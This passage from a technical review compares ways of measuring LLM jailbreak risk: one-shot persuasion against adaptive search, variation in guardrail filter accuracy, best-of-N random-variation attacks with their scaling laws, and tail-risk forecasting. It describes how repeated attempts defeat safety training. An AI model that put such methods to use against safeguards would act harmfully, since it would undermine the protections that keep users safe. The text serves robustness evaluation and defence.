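Two other comparisons involve the right kinds of model but don't measure both sensitivity to small perturbations and vulnerability to attack. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Claude models. One-shot persuasion succeeded on 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of the prompts each model answered, and adaptive search on 10.1%, 9.7% and 12.1%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but two rankings of three models match by chance one time in six, and persuasion is itself a deliberate attack. The highest one-shot rate is about 14 times the lowest, while the highest search rate is only 1.25 times the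 lowest, so one-shot results would greatly overstate how much the models differ under sustained attack.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) studied models that screen prompts for harmful content. One filter's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the instruction template. The paper suggests that filters with stable accuracy across templates may also generalise better, a reasonable hypothesis to test on new attacks. Such a test should keep the template fixed, because ordinary prompt settings can also affect attack success. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) examines this effect by comparing attacks on the same model with and without an alignment prompt.

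### Repeating a request with random variations

An attacker who can try many times needs only one success. If each random variation of a request succeeds with probability θ, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − θ)^N. At θ = 1%, this chance is 63% after 100 attempts. But θ varies between requests. If it is 10% for one request in ten and 0 for the rest, the average is still 1%, yet 100 attempts succeed on only 10% of requests.

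*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success across a set of requests grows roughly as a power law in N, the number of attempts per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues derive such a law in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026). They assume that θ, the probability that a single attempt succeeds, follows a beta distribution across requests, with parameters α and β. For large N, the share of requests for which every attempt fails is then proportional to N^(−α). With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the success rate is 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

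In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. Biroli tested five language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters by adding Gaussian noise to their embeddings, the numerical vectors that represent tokens inside a model. The exponent drifted as N grew. In Biroli's statistical model, the logarithm of a request's average success probability is roughly normally distributed across requests, so the curve keeps bending. When fitted to data from at most 100 attempts, this statistical model predicted results for up to 10,000.

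The average success rate for a single attempt can be misleading about the risk from repeated attempts. Biroli's fitted values imply that a single attempt succeeds about 5% of the time on both Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But after 100 attempts, the success rate would be about 97% on the 3B model and 63% on the 7B model, because the 7B model's failures are concentrated in fewer requests. Biroli chose the noise scale separately for each model to keep the rates comparable, so these results don't show which model is safer.

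Random variation compares better with optimised attacks on language models than on images, where even the best of 700,000 random directions is a poor approximation of the worst-case direction. Feng and colleagues gave random variation and an optimised attack the same number of attempts against GPT-4.1-mini, and found that random variation did worse on the first attempt but was ahead by the 15th. But in *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024), more complex attacks succeeded more often than random variations, though they took longer to run. Biroli's model excludes searches that build each attempt on the last, so extrapolating from random attempts can't predict how well such a search would do.

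Part of the growth with N may come from random sampling rather than rewording. Language models usually choose tokens at random according to their probabilities, so sending the same prompt again can also produce a different answer. To measure sensitivity to the input, an evaluator should send the unchanged prompt as many times as the reworded ones and compare the failure rates.

The average and worst cases also differ across queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − F^n, where F is the share of queries below the threshold. If one query in 10,000 exceeds it, a test of 100 queries will probably include none, but 10,000 queries from users will include at least one 63% of the time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast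 the worst of up to 90,000. A method based on the tail of the distribution had an average error of 1.67 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 2.37 for a log-normal fit. These forecasts apply to queries that arrive at random, but an attacker can search for worse ones.

### Where the image argument fails

The half-space formula assumes that an input can move smoothly towards a flat boundary. Text can only change by whole tokens, and a linear prediction can be wrong for even one replacement. Chan and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by varying how many replacements the gradient was used to shortlist for each position. With up to 30% of tokens replaced, using only the gradient's first choice gave a loss of 8.91, barely above the 8.52 for random tokens. Shortlisting 100 tokens and trying each one gave a loss of 11.65. Much of the attack's strength therefore came from running the model on the candidates.

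Gaussian noise added to token embeddings can be made arbitrarily small, unlike an edit to text, but the noisy vectors generally don't correspond to real tokens. An evaluator who could estimate the distance to a decision boundary in embedding space still wouldn't know how many typos or changed words an attacker needs. A harmful response also depends on a long series of token choices, so there may be no single boundary to measure.

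The factor of √d comes from spreading a perturbation thinly over many coordinates, most of which hardly matter, whereas a typo changes one or two tokens completely and leaves the others alone. A 128-token input to the smallest GPT-2 has 98,304 embedding coordinates, so √d is about 314, but with up to 30% of tokens replaced, the full attack raised that model's loss only about 1.5 times as much as random tokens did. The two ratios measure different things, and the attack could change only the same positions as the random control, but correcting a text measurement by √d would still be unjustified.

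Counting failures works for language models as it does for images. If N independent random variations of a prompt produce no errors, the upper limit on the failure rate for such variations is about 3/N. This limit doesn't apply to other kinds of rewording or to prompts that an attacker has searched for.
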